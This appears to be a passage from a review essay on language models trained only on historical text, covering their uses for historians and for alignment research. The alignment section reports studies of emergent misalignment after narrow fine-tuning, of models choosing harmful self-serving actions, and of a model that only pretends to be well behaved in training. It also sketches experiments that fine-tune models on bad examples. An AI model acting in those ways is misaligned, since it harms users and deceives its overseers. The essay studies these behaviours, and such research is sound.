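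Even a perfect score would show only that a model fits the surviving texts, a limit that *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* places on all such models. The existing work on moral questions doesn't compare a historical model with a modern model imitating the past. Yakura and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for its own verdicts, not for those of someone in 1930, so its disagreements with talkie don't show how well it could have imitated the period. It would take little effort to repeat the twelve questions with an instruction to answer as someone in 1930 would, and the answers could be checked against passages on the same subjects printed before 1931.

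### How modern models caricature the past

When GPT-6 Astra is told to write something from 1884, the dating program usually places the result within four years of that date. But Underwood and colleagues found that strong modern models exaggerate the ways old prose differs from present-day norms. In their imitations of nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women are excessively pious. The researchers call this a "Wardour Street" style, after the London street once known for imitation antiques.

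Modern models may also imitate the most famous writing of a period rather than its ordinary writing. Benjamin Breen gave talkie and GPT-5.5 similar requests for a poem. In Res Obscura, he describes GPT-5.5's poem as vaguely like T. S. Eliot and talkie's as doggerel, but says the doggerel is closer to the verse people printed before 1930. One pair of poems is weak evidence, but the same tendency could affect the opinions models imitate. A model asked for a Victorian view of marriage might produce the stern patriarch of later novels and films, when the typical magazine article was milder or about something else.

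Other errors make the past sound too much like the present. An 1888 medical textbook says that the "real cause" of blood flow is the contraction of the heart. A modern model's answer to the same question calls this the "primary driver", which changes the claim by allowing for other causes.

When a modern model imitates the past, caricature would make its answer about working wives, for example, harsher than the period's own writing, while leftover modern assumptions would make it milder. These errors might cancel out on one question but not on another, so a researcher can't correct for them by assuming that imitations are always too harsh or always too mild.

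### Reflection or ignorance?

Underwood and colleagues think that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from "higher levels of self-conscious reflection" rather than from keeping models ignorant of later events. They draw on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that people understand the past through a "fusion of horizons", in which the interpreter's assumptions meet those of the text, and not by reconstructing the past free of the present. They point out that a historical model has to give up some of its purity anyway to talk with people today.

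The results give this idea some support. Scores on the writing tasks rose from 26.0 for GPT-4o in 2024 to 71.7 for GPT-5.6 in 2026, possibly as a side effect of training models to reason. Reasoning models can also recognise many of their own failures. When Underwood and colleagues paired a model's low-scoring answers with authentic ones, the model picked the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 spotted a fake sentence about sleeves, supposedly from an 1870s ladies' magazine, because a real fashion writer would have named the fabric and the type of sleeve.

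A model's ignorance of the modern world doesn't guarantee that it represents the past well. When Grigorian and Yaghoobian prompted TimeCapsuleLLM about a computer, it wrote about an enlarged lung. They interpret this as a plausible Victorian chain of ideas, from calculation through mortality statistics to disease. A simpler explanation is that a small model produced incoherent text, and they report no test that would distinguish between the two. A modern model could have explained that in 1875 a computer was a person who did calculations.

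But reflection helps more with writing a convincing character than with finding out what people thought. The models that identified their own failures did so by comparing their answers with an authentic one, which a researcher asking a new question doesn't have. A modern model's reflections on the Victorians also draw on what later writers have said about them. If those writers exaggerated Victorian prudery, the model's answers may exaggerate it too, and a judge trained on the same writers may rate them as accurate. A historical model's answers can at least contradict the modern view, because its training text contains almost nothing by the people who formed that view.

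A historian who questions talkie brings a modern point of view to the exchange, just as a reader does to an old book, so Gadamer's argument doesn't require the model to supply both the past and the present horizon. The model's role is to represent the old texts as faithfully as possible, and later knowledge makes that harder.

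## What can historians and social scientists do with them?

Breen (2026) argues in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* that the most important consideration in choosing a historical problem for an AI model is whether anyone can clearly prove or disprove a proposed solution. He was writing about the newest commercial models, which he has used to decode seventeenth-century letters. The same test suits historical language models, because they produce period prose easily but recall facts badly. Their output is therefore of little use without something to check it against.

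### Breen's ranking of uses

Five months earlier, in Res Obscura, Breen had ranked the research uses of historical models from worst to best. He considered using a model in place of primary sources the worst. He ranked a chatbot that plays Abraham Lincoln slightly higher, but still called it "a ruse". A model trained on nineteenth-century text would sound more like Lincoln than a modern model does, but it would have no access to his private thoughts, so whatever it wrote about his depression would be fiction.

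Breen then lists four uses that he thinks could work, apparently again in ascending order. The first is exploring the "mental furniture" of a period, meaning its habitual assumptions, authorities and vocabulary. For example, a historian could train a model further on the works of Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit scholar, and see which authorities it cites on volcanoes. The second is asking counterfactual questions, such as what probability a model with a 1911 cutoff assigns to a world war. The third is post-training one base model on several genres, such as herbals or the testimony of accused criminals, to compare the assumptions that each brings out.

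The most ambitious proposals are simulations with many characters. Breen imagines simulating a thousand ordinary French people, based on parish registers, court testimony and inventories of dead people's belongings, and having them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. He also suggests using different juries to rerun the 1925 Scopes trial, in which Tennessee prosecuted a teacher for teaching evolution.

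Breen's own later test would nearly reverse this order. A historian can look up which authorities Kircher cited, but not how a debate among a thousand invented people should have ended. Breen concedes that the simulation would not reveal what happened in 1789 and calls it "structured speculation". The characters are also a problem, because an inventory lists a dead baker's ovens and debts but seldom his opinions. The model would have to supply those from the published text it learned from, most of which bakers did not write.

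### Assumptions and changes of meaning

Authors seldom state assumptions they expect every reader to share, so these are hard to find with a keyword search. When Breen asked talkie about the distant future, its answer mentioned Heaven and "the end of all things terrestrial". A present-day writer would be more likely to think of science fiction or the climate. One answer may be a fluke, but it suggests a pattern a historian could look for in old magazines.

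Changes in word meaning are easier to check, because dated dictionaries and books record them. Luo and colleagues asked a chat version of TypewriterLM to define nine words whose use changed with industrialisation. It gave senses connected with railways or trade for "train", "wheel", "traffic" and "gear", and older or narrower senses for "coach", "stamp", "matches", "fellow" and "railway". It defined a coach as a vehicle "drawn by two horses", and its definition of "matches" left out the kind used to light fires.

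Luo and colleagues call this a preliminary exploration and note that a different prompt might bring out a different sense of a word. Some of the model's definitions would be poor for any year. It defined a wheel as a disk "revolved by a locomotive", though carts had wheels long before locomotives existed. TypewriterLM was trained on text from 1700 to 1913, so the test can show that the model learned both senses of a word, but not when one became more common than the other.

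To date a change, researchers need a separate model for each period. Fittschen, Li and colleagues trained models from scratch on modest historical corpora for this purpose in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. These models followed the divisions between periods more closely than fine-tuned modern models did, and took less computing.

Historians can study many questions about meaning, though, without having a model write anything. Göttlich and colleagues describe a project by Chen, Duffy and Weigand, who used a language model to convert uses of the word "race" in British scientific writing into numbers that reflect the surrounding text. This let them track shifts between biological, analytical and social meanings. Cummins and Noble used language models to extract religious language from British wills of 1300–1850, to separate sincere from nominal piety.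 A sceptical reader can trace the results of both methods to particular documents and check whether the model misread them, which isn't possible with a definition generated by TypewriterLM.

### How a norm varied between genres

A model's probabilities might show, as discussed above, whether novels accepted some behaviour earlier than conduct books did. To limit the effect of wording, a researcher could write two statements that differ only in judgement, $a$ approving and $b$ disapproving, and calculate for each description $c$ of the source

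$$L(c)=\ln p(a\mid c)-\ln p(b\mid c).$$

A single value of $L$ means little, since $a$ may simply be the more natural sentence. The difference between two values is more useful, because most of the effect of wording cancels out. Suppose $L$ is −0.4 for "a conduct book published in 1910" and 0.7 for "a novel published in 1910". The difference is 1.1, and $e^{1.1}\approx 3$, so the odds of approval are three times as high in novels. (These numbers are invented.)

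A little evidence suggests that talkie's probabilities respond to content. Yakura and colleagues attached the endings of twelve moral sentences to the wrong openings and measured the result with talkie's base model. The average negative log probability per token rose from 4.61 to 5.37, so tokens became roughly half as probable on average. The model had evidently learned which endings suit which subjects. The test doesn't show whether the model also distinguishes approval from disapproval.

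Researchers can check the method by reading a random sample of novels and conduct books. They could count how often each of ten norms appears and see whether the model's figures follow the counts. If they did, the model's figure for an eleventh norm would deserve some trust. Underwood and colleagues judge that no published model is accurate enough yet.

### Simulated survey respondents

Checking simulated respondents requires a real survey of the same people, and where one exists there is little need for the simulation. Researchers therefore usually test a model where surveys exist, then use it where they don't. Talkie's training text ends before Gallup's first polls in 1935, but two Ranke-4B models have cutoffs of 1939 and 1946. With access to the weights, a researcher could compare those two models' answers with polls from those years, then ask the same questions of the models with cutoffs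 of 1913 and 1929.

Even a close match could be misleading. Newspapers printed poll results, so a model might have read the answers unless its builders first removed those articles. A model that matched opinion in 1939 might also fail for 1913, because the relation between what people thought and what got into print may have changed. And a model may be right about the national majority but wrong about particular groups, such as farmers or teachers. Underwood and colleagues warn that condensing many documents into one model may flatten the differences between the people who wrote them, and those differences are usually what a social scientist wants from a survey.

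### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Forecasts are much easier to check because the outcomes are known, but a modern model may have been trained on text that reports them. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) concludes that telling such a model to use only what people knew before some date cannot reproduce the ignorance of a model that was never trained on the outcome. It recommends against testing forecasts on events from before a model's training cutoff. A historical model's training text excludes later events unless some leaked in.

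Historians could use such forecasts in arguments over whether contemporaries should have seen an event coming. One forecast settles nothing, though. If a model with a 1913 cutoff gave a general European war within two years a 20% chance, the outbreak of war would not prove it wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. The model would need a record on many smaller questions, such as elections and votes in parliament. The standard measure of such a record is the Brier score,

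$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The choice of questions can bias the result. Lists of famous events contain only things that happened, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would seem able to predict the future. Researchers could avoid this by asking questions that newspapers raised at the time, such as whether a certain bill would pass.

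Göttlich and colleagues mention election forecasting as one aim of the researchers at their workshop, and Luo and colleagues list retrospective forecasting as a future use. We don't yet have good evidence that any historical model forecasts well. Polay and colleagues complain that talkie came with no predictive tool and too little documentation for outsiders to build one. Readers can't use the surprisingness curve that Levine and colleagues published to distinguish foresight from leakage. Even a good forecast would show what the surviving text made likely, which may differ from what people expected. Historians can still use letters and government bond prices to study those expectations.

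### An experiment on living people

The clearest result from a historical model so far concerns people alive today. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert found that people consistently believe morality has declined, even though their ratings of their own contemporaries have stayed fairly stable across repeated surveys. They call this the illusion of moral decline. Yakura and colleagues tested whether an encounter with talkie would weaken the illusion, in an experiment with a preregistered main analysis.

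They recruited 240 English speakers in the United States and the United Kingdom and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants first rated how much people today, 20 years ago and about 100 years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good", on a scale from 1 to 7. They learned which model they had only after giving these ratings. After a short conversation with the model, they played a game in which they predicted its verdict and reason on four of the twelve moral questions discussed earlier, with up to three attempts and feedback after each. They then talked to the model freely and gave the ratings again. The median session took 22 minutes.

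The main measure is the rating for people today minus the rating for people 100 years ago, so a negative number means perceived decline. A participant who first rates people today 4 and people a century ago 6 has a gap of 4 − 6 = −2. If the same participant's second ratings are 4 and 5, the gap is −1. The change is +1, so the perceived decline has shrunk by one point.

| Average before and after | Talkie group | GPT-5.5 group |
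|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 → 4.66 | 5.54 → 5.39 |
| Rating of people 20 years ago | 5.62 → 5.24 | 5.65 → 5.45 |
| Gap between today and 100 years ago | −0.80 → 0.07 | −0.61 → −0.54 |
| Share who say people value goodness less today than 100 years ago | 61.2% → 40.5% | 53.8% → 50.4% |

Perceived decline shrank by 0.87 points in the talkie group and by 0.08 in the other. The difference of 0.79 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 1.15, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Dividing it by the typical variation in individual changes, about 1.4 points, gives a standardised effect size ($d$) of 0.56, which researchers usually call medium. Participants rated the past lower rather than the present higher, and the talkie group ended up seeing no decline on average.

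Participants also rated how well people lived up to their own values, and these ratings moved in the same direction but by less (0.82 points against 0.21). Those who had used talkie were more likely to say that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but not significantly more likely to say that it had made them reconsider their own values. One wrote of wondering "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking".

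### What the experiment leaves open

The two groups used models that differed in much more than their training cutoff. Talkie is smaller, less coherent and older in style than GPT-5.5, and its modern twin would have been a closer control. Participants also knew which model they had, and the researchers tested them on its training data before they began. Being told that a chatbot comes from 1930 may affect people regardless of what it writes. Showing another group the same answers without the label could measure this effect.

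Participants gave their second ratings minutes after the conversation, so nobody knows whether the change lasts a week. They may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, because they answered the same question before and after a session about old views on race and women.

The subject matter probably contributed too, and Yakura and colleagues accept that it may explain part of the effect. They chose some of the moral questions from topics on which opinion had changed most, and participants used their free conversation to ask about equality and homosexuality. Ratings of both kindness and honesty fell, even though a person can hold harsh views on these subjects and still value honesty.

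The talkie group also lowered their ratings of people 20 years ago further, by about 0.30 points on the scale of perceived decline, although nothing in talkie's training text describes 2006. The researchers suggest that participants who lowered their rating for the distant past adjusted the nearer one to fit. The result would fit equally well if participants had drawn the crude conclusion that the past in general was worse.

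It is also unclear whether the participants became more accurate. Surveys of moral opinion don't go back to the 1920s, so we can't tell whether 4.66 is closer to the truth than 5.49. The average gap after the session was close to zero, which is consistent with morality having been stable. But a longer session on the same twelve questions might have pushed the gap well past zero and given participants the illusion that morality had improved.

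### Four requirements for a valid experiment

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments of this kind. One is *historical grounding*, which concerns the material that the model's picture of the period is based on. Another is *temporal integrity*, which means that the cutoff holds in the whole system participants use, including its prompts, safety filters and any search tool. Researchers have to test the assembled system, because asking a model whether it knows about later events doesn't prove that the cutoff holds.

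*Interaction specification* covers what participants saw and how much of it the study's designers had fixed in advance. Anyone who chooses both the questions and which of the model's answers to show can create the contrast between past and present that the study then reports as a finding. *Comparative attribution* covers what the control condition holds constant. The researchers recommend measuring the differences that remain between conditions, such as length and style, and limiting the causal claim to what those differences allow.

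Their own study does well on specification, since they fixed the reference answers beforehand and published most of the procedure. Their causal claim is suitably modest, since they attribute the effect to the historical condition as a whole. The study is weakest on temporal integrity, because Claude helped to train talkie's chat version and some text from after 1930 reached the model's corpus. A few facts about the New Deal would hardly matter here. Leaked values could matter more, but they would presumably make talkie's answers more like GPT-5.5's, so they are more likely to have weakened the effect than to have produced it.

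The requirements can also rule out experiments. Yakura and colleagues imagine continuing talkie's training to 1950 in two versions, one of them on text with the Second World War removed. People could then ask both versions what had seemed inevitable. As they admit, no record exists of a 1950 without the war, so the version trained without it could never meet the requirement of historical grounding.

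### From a model's answer to the archive

The soundest procedure for historians is to use a model to generate a hypothesis, then test it against documents. They could turn Talkie's answer about Heaven into research in four steps.

1. The historian asks talkie's base model about the distant future in several wordings, a hundred times each, and counts the answers that mention God or the afterlife. Talkie's modern twin gets the same prompts. If it brings in religion just as often, the pattern probably has nothing to do with the period.
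2. The historian turns the pattern into a claim that could be false, such as "most magazine articles of 1870–1900 that predict life a century ahead refer to religion", and writes down in advance what count would refute it.
3. The historian draws a sample of such articles without the model's help and reads them. A search for articles that mention Heaven would only find support. It would miss "What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years", which the *Ladies' Home Journal* printed in 1900 and which predicted ready-cooked meals and strawberries as large as apples.
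4. The published work cites the articles. The model appears in a note on method, with its version, the prompts and the number of other ideas from it that came to nothing.

The last item matters because a model can produce fifty suggestions in an afternoon, and a few will find some support by chance. Researchers can also learn about the model from a failed hypothesis. If magazine writers turn out to have been mostly secular about the future, talkie's piety may have come from older books, or from the etiquette manuals in its post-training.

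### Teaching, false quotations and controlled access

The same procedure works in a classroom on a smaller scale. Yakura and colleagues propose letting students question a period model in schools, museums and archives and compare its answers with the historical record, so that they learn about AI as well as history. A teacher might hand out one of talkie's answers and ask the class to find a document from the same decade that contradicts it, which would also teach them how narrow the model is. Yakura and colleagues also suggest a game in which players can change the past only by persuading its inhabitants, using arguments that would have made sense to people at the time.

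Without such a task, students are likely to accept the answers without question. Underwood and colleagues worry about people asking a model what the Victorians thought, because there is currently no easy way to tell an accurate answer from a caricature.

Invented quotations are the most practical danger. A sentence from talkie has the diction of 1900, and it looks like evidence once somebody pastes it into an essay with a name and a date. A teacher who searches for it will find nothing, but many genuine documents aren't online either, so the search can't prove the quotation false. The only reliable rule is to require a source document for every quotation. Software could help by marking generated passages when a user copies them.

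Offensive answers can also mislead readers about how widely an opinion was shared. Talkie's public chat page hides some of these answers behind a notice that the content is "potentially inappropriate". Polay and colleagues say an accurate warning would describe the answer as probably incomplete and, at best, a narrow perspective on the past. This seems right. The current notice warns readers that an opinion may upset them, but they also need to know that other people at the time disagreed with it. At the end of the moral-decline experiment, the researchers explained that the models' answers did not represent the researchers' own views and that the study did not aim to promote historical views. Luo and colleagues plan to add safety warnings and guardrails to future releases of their model.

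Göttlich and colleagues are deliberately keeping the racism and misogyny of the sources in their Ranke-4B models, so that scholars can study how people expressed them. They also intend to control who can use the models. According to one summary of the project's page, they will limit access to researchers, through a scholarly framework meant to prevent misuse. The daily.dev summary mentioned earlier describes a looser plan, in which the controls concern sensitive content. The team has published no detailed rules for either version.

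There is a reasonable case for some control over access. A model with a 1939 cutoff could write new fascist pamphlets on request, fitted to a present-day reader's questions, while a library can only offer scans of existing ones. But talkie and TypewriterLM are already free to download, so restricting one more model would prevent only some of the misuse. It would also make the team's findings harder to check, which is the more serious drawback for historical research. The team could reduce this problem by letting any qualified critic rerun the prompts behind a published claim, including critics who expect the claim to fail.

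## What can alignment researchers learn from them?

Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems act as people intend and avoid doing harm. They have found many unwanted behaviors in modern models, such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Finding the source of a behavior is harder, because nearly every model they can test was trained on text from the web. Historical models could serve as a comparison, but nobody appears to have published a test of one for sycophancy, deception or the way it describes itself, and the closest experiments all used modern models.

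### One ancestor for nearly all models

Nearly all current models learned from the web or from the output of other web-trained models, so Levine and colleagues regard them as close relatives, however much they differ in behaviour and ability. This makes agreement between models weaker evidence than it looks. If twelve models from different companies all flatter their users, they may all have learned this from the same forums, and the finding may not hold for language models in general.

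A formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much evidence is lost. If the results for any two of $n$ models have a correlation of $\rho$, the models are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With twelve models and an invented correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. A single unrelated model would then tell the researcher almost as much as the twelve relatives together.

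Talkie's chat version is not such a model, because Claude helped to train it. The base model is a better candidate. The download page for the weights, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the modern twin for controlled comparisons. But the twin comes only as a base model, so comparing how the two behave in conversation requires first giving both the same post-training.

In *talkie-1930-coder*, the programmer ricdomolm reports doing something like this for coding, fine-tuning both talkie and the twin on the same 100,000 records of software agents at work. Each model then tried to fix 446 problems in real software. Talkie solved an average of 4.48% (about 20 problems) over five runs, and the twin solved an average of 5.75% (about 26) over three. Talkie's runs ranged from 16 to 23 problems solved, so the difference could be partly chance.

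Talkie had read almost nothing about computers before this fine-tuning, while the twin had read a great deal of the web, so the fine-tuning examples must have supplied most of the little skill both models ended up with. But both scores are very low, and web knowledge might matter more for a stronger model. The same design would also work for testing whether sycophancy comes from the web. If talkie and the twin flattered users equally after identical post-training, and neither did so before, the web would be an unlikely source of the habit.

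Underwood and colleagues scored how well free writing by language models, including talkie, could pass for human. They found that every model's writing showed some of a shared "LLM style". Some of that style may therefore come from the way language models generate text, regardless of their training data. In talkie's chat version, it could also come from Claude.

### Testing for flattery and for the spread of bad behaviour

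A researcher could run a simple sycophancy test on a historical model by showing it a weak essay in favour of tariffs. In half the runs the user claims to have written the essay, and in the other half the user says a stranger wrote it. The researcher then measures how much more the model praises the essay when the user claims to be the author.

The existing chat version of talkie would be a poor subject for this test because it was tuned on etiquette manuals, many of which teach readers to compliment people. Its praise might come from those manuals rather than from human text in general. It would be better to tune both base models on plain material, such as encyclopedia entries, without using Claude.

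Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour after narrow fine-tuning, is a more interesting case because the evidence already points to pretraining as the source. In the original experiments by Betley and colleagues, a model fine-tuned on about 6,000 examples of insecure code gave harmful answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a broader set of 48 questions fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of person who would write such code without a good reason.

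The same paper identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activations that fine-tuning uses with all four unrelated kinds of bad example. These directions existed before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations during fine-tuning cut the rate of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad examples raised the rate to as high as 45.4%.

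Since the directions were there already, the model must have learned them from text it was trained on earlier. They could have come from web text in particular, which includes trolling and stories about evil machines, or from human writing of any period, since Victorian novels also have many villains. A historical model could help decide between these explanations. Insecure code would be a strange thing to train talkie on, but its corpus contains a lot of household advice. A researcher could train it on several thousand recipes that recommend a poisonous green dye for sweets, then ask it about unrelated matters such as lending money or caring for a sick relative. As a control, a second copy of talkie would be trained on the same recipes presented as exercises for food inspectors.

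A modern judge would mark many of talkie's ordinary answers on race as harmful even before fine-tuning, so a high rate of harmful answers afterwards would not show that fine-tuning caused them. The questions should concern lying, theft and cruelty, on which writers in 1930 and today largely agree, and the result should be the change from talkie's rate before fine-tuning.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Earlier work had reported that a little good data could quickly reverse the misalignment, but most of that apparent recovery disappeared when the new study controlled for response length. The two sets of answers in the recipe experiment should therefore match in length as well as content.

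### Does text about AI shape how an AI behaves?

A present-day model is trained on a great deal of text about AI, including science fiction in which machines turn on their makers and research papers that describe how models might deceive people. Developers then tell the model that it is an AI assistant. It might draw on that text to play the role, and warnings about dangerous AI could then help produce the behaviour they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

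*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of this idea. The researchers compared four models that differed only in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed documents about AI, which made up 9.3% of the main pretraining set, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic news articles, stories, lectures and research papers. These described AIs behaving badly under temptation for one model and AIs behaving well for the other.

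Each of the test's 4,174 questions described an "AI assistant" in a difficult position, such as designing its own successor, and offered one acceptable action and one harmful action that would serve the AI's interests. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the scenarios in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles. They held back the 1,503 drawn from textbooks to see whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often each base model chose the harmful action.

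| Text about AI in pretraining | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Each question has two options, so random guessing would choose the harmful action 50% of the time. The model trained on ordinary text chose it 45% of the time, so on average it was close to guessing. It could have no clear expectation about what an AI would do, or strong expectations that cancel out across questions. Either way, the 45% does not show a strong inclination to misbehave.

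Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. Adding stories of bad behaviour raised the rate by six points on the questions they were written for and not at all on the others. The fall from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions shows that the good examples taught more than a list of answers. Still, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and choosing between two written options is very different from taking an action.

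Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The effect of pretraining survived. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But after post-training, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour also did better than the ordinary one, which doesn't fit the simple idea that models copy the behaviour in their training text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to target in post-training.

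### A control group from before computers

Tice and colleagues had to use word lists to filter text about AI out of their web data. The filtered model still learned basic facts about AI, and it was trained on millions of pages by people who live among computers. A historical model's training data contains almost nothing about either, so a researcher could measure the effect of the first few stories about AI before thousands of others dilute it.

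Even the old corpora have some stories about machines threatening people. Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its machines because it feared they would come to dominate people, and in Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master" (1899) a chess-playing automaton appears to kill its inventor. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" and ends with the robots wiping out nearly all of humanity, reached English readers in the 1920s. It could therefore be in talkie's corpus, but it should not be in TypewriterLM's unless a copy got through the filters.

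The most obvious comparison, asking talkie and its modern twin the same questions, would be hard to interpret. The two corpora differ in almost everything, so a difference in the answers could come from old ideas about duty as easily as from the absence of AI in talkie's corpus. Talkie also wouldn't recognize the term "AI assistant", and might interpret "assistant" as a person working in a shop. A researcher could instead describe "an engine that answers letters and keeps its owner's accounts", but the description would itself suggest how the engine behaves. Researchers would need to try several descriptions to see how much the answers depend on them.

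A cleaner method would be to train copies of one historical model on different additional texts. Evans proposed something similar in his talk as a way to save money. Builders would train one model on text up to a given date, then continue training one copy on more old text and another on newer text. Alignment researchers could train one copy of TypewriterLM on more ordinary text from before 1913, a second on the same text plus stories of faithful mechanical clerks, and a third on the same text plus stories of treacherous ones.

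Forking the model late in training should be enough, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from adding good examples only in the last tenth of training. For TypewriterLM, the last tenth would be about 14 billion tokens, and 1% of that is 140 million, roughly the length of a thousand long novels. A modern model would have to write that text. The vocabulary rule that Luo and colleagues used for their tuning examples could keep out modern words, though it would do less to keep out modern ideas of what a machine is like. Those ideas would matter less here than in a study of period opinion, because the experiment would only compare copies of the same model.

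In the talkie report, Levine and colleagues thank Tice and Radmard for discussions, but neither group has published a combined experiment.

Such an experiment could also provide evidence about an argument in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). The paper suggests that a model starts post-training with a concept of an AI assistant, and could fill in that character as either truly well behaved or only pretending to be. Both characters would give the same answers during training, so post-training could not correct a wrong choice. A historical model has no such ready-made character, so post-training would have to build one from the closest things in its training text, perhaps a clerk, a butler or an encyclopedia. If the resulting model deceived people less often than a modern model given the same training, that would give the argument some support. But historical models are probably still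 too weak to deceive anyone competently, so a low rate of deception would be expected even if the argument were wrong.

### ProgressGym and the errors of an era

An AI trained to reflect what people approve of today will also reflect their mistakes. If many people take advice from it, it may help keep those mistakes in place, an effect researchers call value lock-in. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual forms of post-training cannot prevent this, because they fit a model to the preferences of one moment. The paper proposes "progress alignment", in which an AI learns from history how moral views change and takes the direction of change into account.

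An example with invented numbers shows how lock-in might work. Suppose that 30% of people condemn some practice and that the share would normally rise by two points a year. An AI that condemns it in 30% of its answers pulls people back by 5% of the gap each year. The rise stops when the two forces balance:

$$0.05\,(p-0.30)=0.02 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.70.$$

Opinion never gets past 70%. If the developers instead retrain the AI every year, but on text that lags ten years behind opinion, opinion keeps changing at a steady rate $g$, where $g=0.02-0.05\times 10g$. That is about 1.3 points a year, a third slower than without the AI. Corpora always contain old text, so some lag is likely even if developers update the model often.

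To study the problem, Qiu and colleagues collected 38 GB of text from 1221 to 2022 and made eighteen models, two for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They started from Meta's Llama 3, in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, and continued its training on text from each century. They then trained the models to follow instructions, using conversations that GPT-4 had selected as timeless and neutral about values. These are not historical language models in the sense used here, because even the thirteenth-century ones retain what Llama 3 learned from later text, including text about the abolition of slavery.

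Each model stands in for the people of its century. To compare values, the researchers asked a model 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and worldviews and condensed the answers into 19 numbers, written $\phi$. An AI agent then moves through the centuries, learning at each step from the preferences of that century's model. The agent has three tasks.

**Follow.** The agent should match the values of the current century. Its score is the sum of the similarities between its own values and those of the century's model,

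$$U=\sum_n \langle \phi(\hat s_n),\phi(\theta_n)\rangle,$$

where $\hat s_n$ is the model for century $n$ and $\theta_n$ the agent at that point. The researchers measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so each century can add at most 1.

**Predict.** The agent should match the values of later centuries using only what it has learned so far. The scoring gives more weight to centuries further in the future.

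**Coevolve.** The agent also influences the people. The researchers fine-tune the stand-in for each century on the agent's outputs, which creates the feedback loop behind lock-in. They then check whether the stand-in's values move towards those that later centuries held in the historical record.

Qiu and colleagues tried two kinds of method. "Lifelong" alignment retrains the agent on each century's preferences as they arrive. "Extrapolative" alignment projects the recent trend in those preferences forward and trains the agent on the result. The table gives the scores for versions that build on the previous century's agent and use direct preference optimisation, the technique that Levine and colleagues used for talkie. Higher scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a column.

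| Method | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

The method that makes no predictions did best at Predict. Extrapolation helped only in the feedback loop, and there the lifelong method scored almost as well (38.65) when the researchers switched to the older technique of reinforcement learning from human feedback. With that technique, second-order extrapolation did best at Predict, but both extrapolative methods failed to complete Coevolve because the models stopped following instructions. The training technique often mattered more than whether the method extrapolated. Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

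The stand-ins are a bigger weakness. Qiu and colleagues concede that their models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. This may be partly because of the modern base and partly because of the text. Going by the number and average length of the documents, about two-thirds of the corpus comes from Pile of Law, a collection of legal documents. If most of that is recent, the later models differ from the earlier ones in genre as well as date, and a fall in religious language could partly be due to a larger share of contracts and court opinions.

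Models trained from scratch would remove the hindsight, which matters most for Predict. A Ranke-4B model with a 1913 cutoff could make a real forecast of moral opinion in 1946. But builders couldn't reproduce the full series of centuries this way, because text is already very scarce for a cutoff of 1543 and would be even scarcer for a model standing in for the thirteenth century.

Better models would not settle what counts as progress, either. ProgressGym takes no position on which way morality should move. Its score rewards an agent for agreeing with later centuries, so an agent in 1913 that foresaw the growth of fascism in the next three decades would get credit for it over that period. The score measures how well an agent predicts moral change. Researchers still have to judge whether a change was an improvement, because the historical record can't show that.

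### Getting beyond the training text

To correct its era's errors, an AI would have to reach conclusions that few or none of its sources state. There is little evidence that historical models can do this in any subject. The best example is still the decoding function that talkie wrote in Python. The function suggests that talkie has some grasp of what an inverse is, and talkie could not have copied it from a 1930 book.

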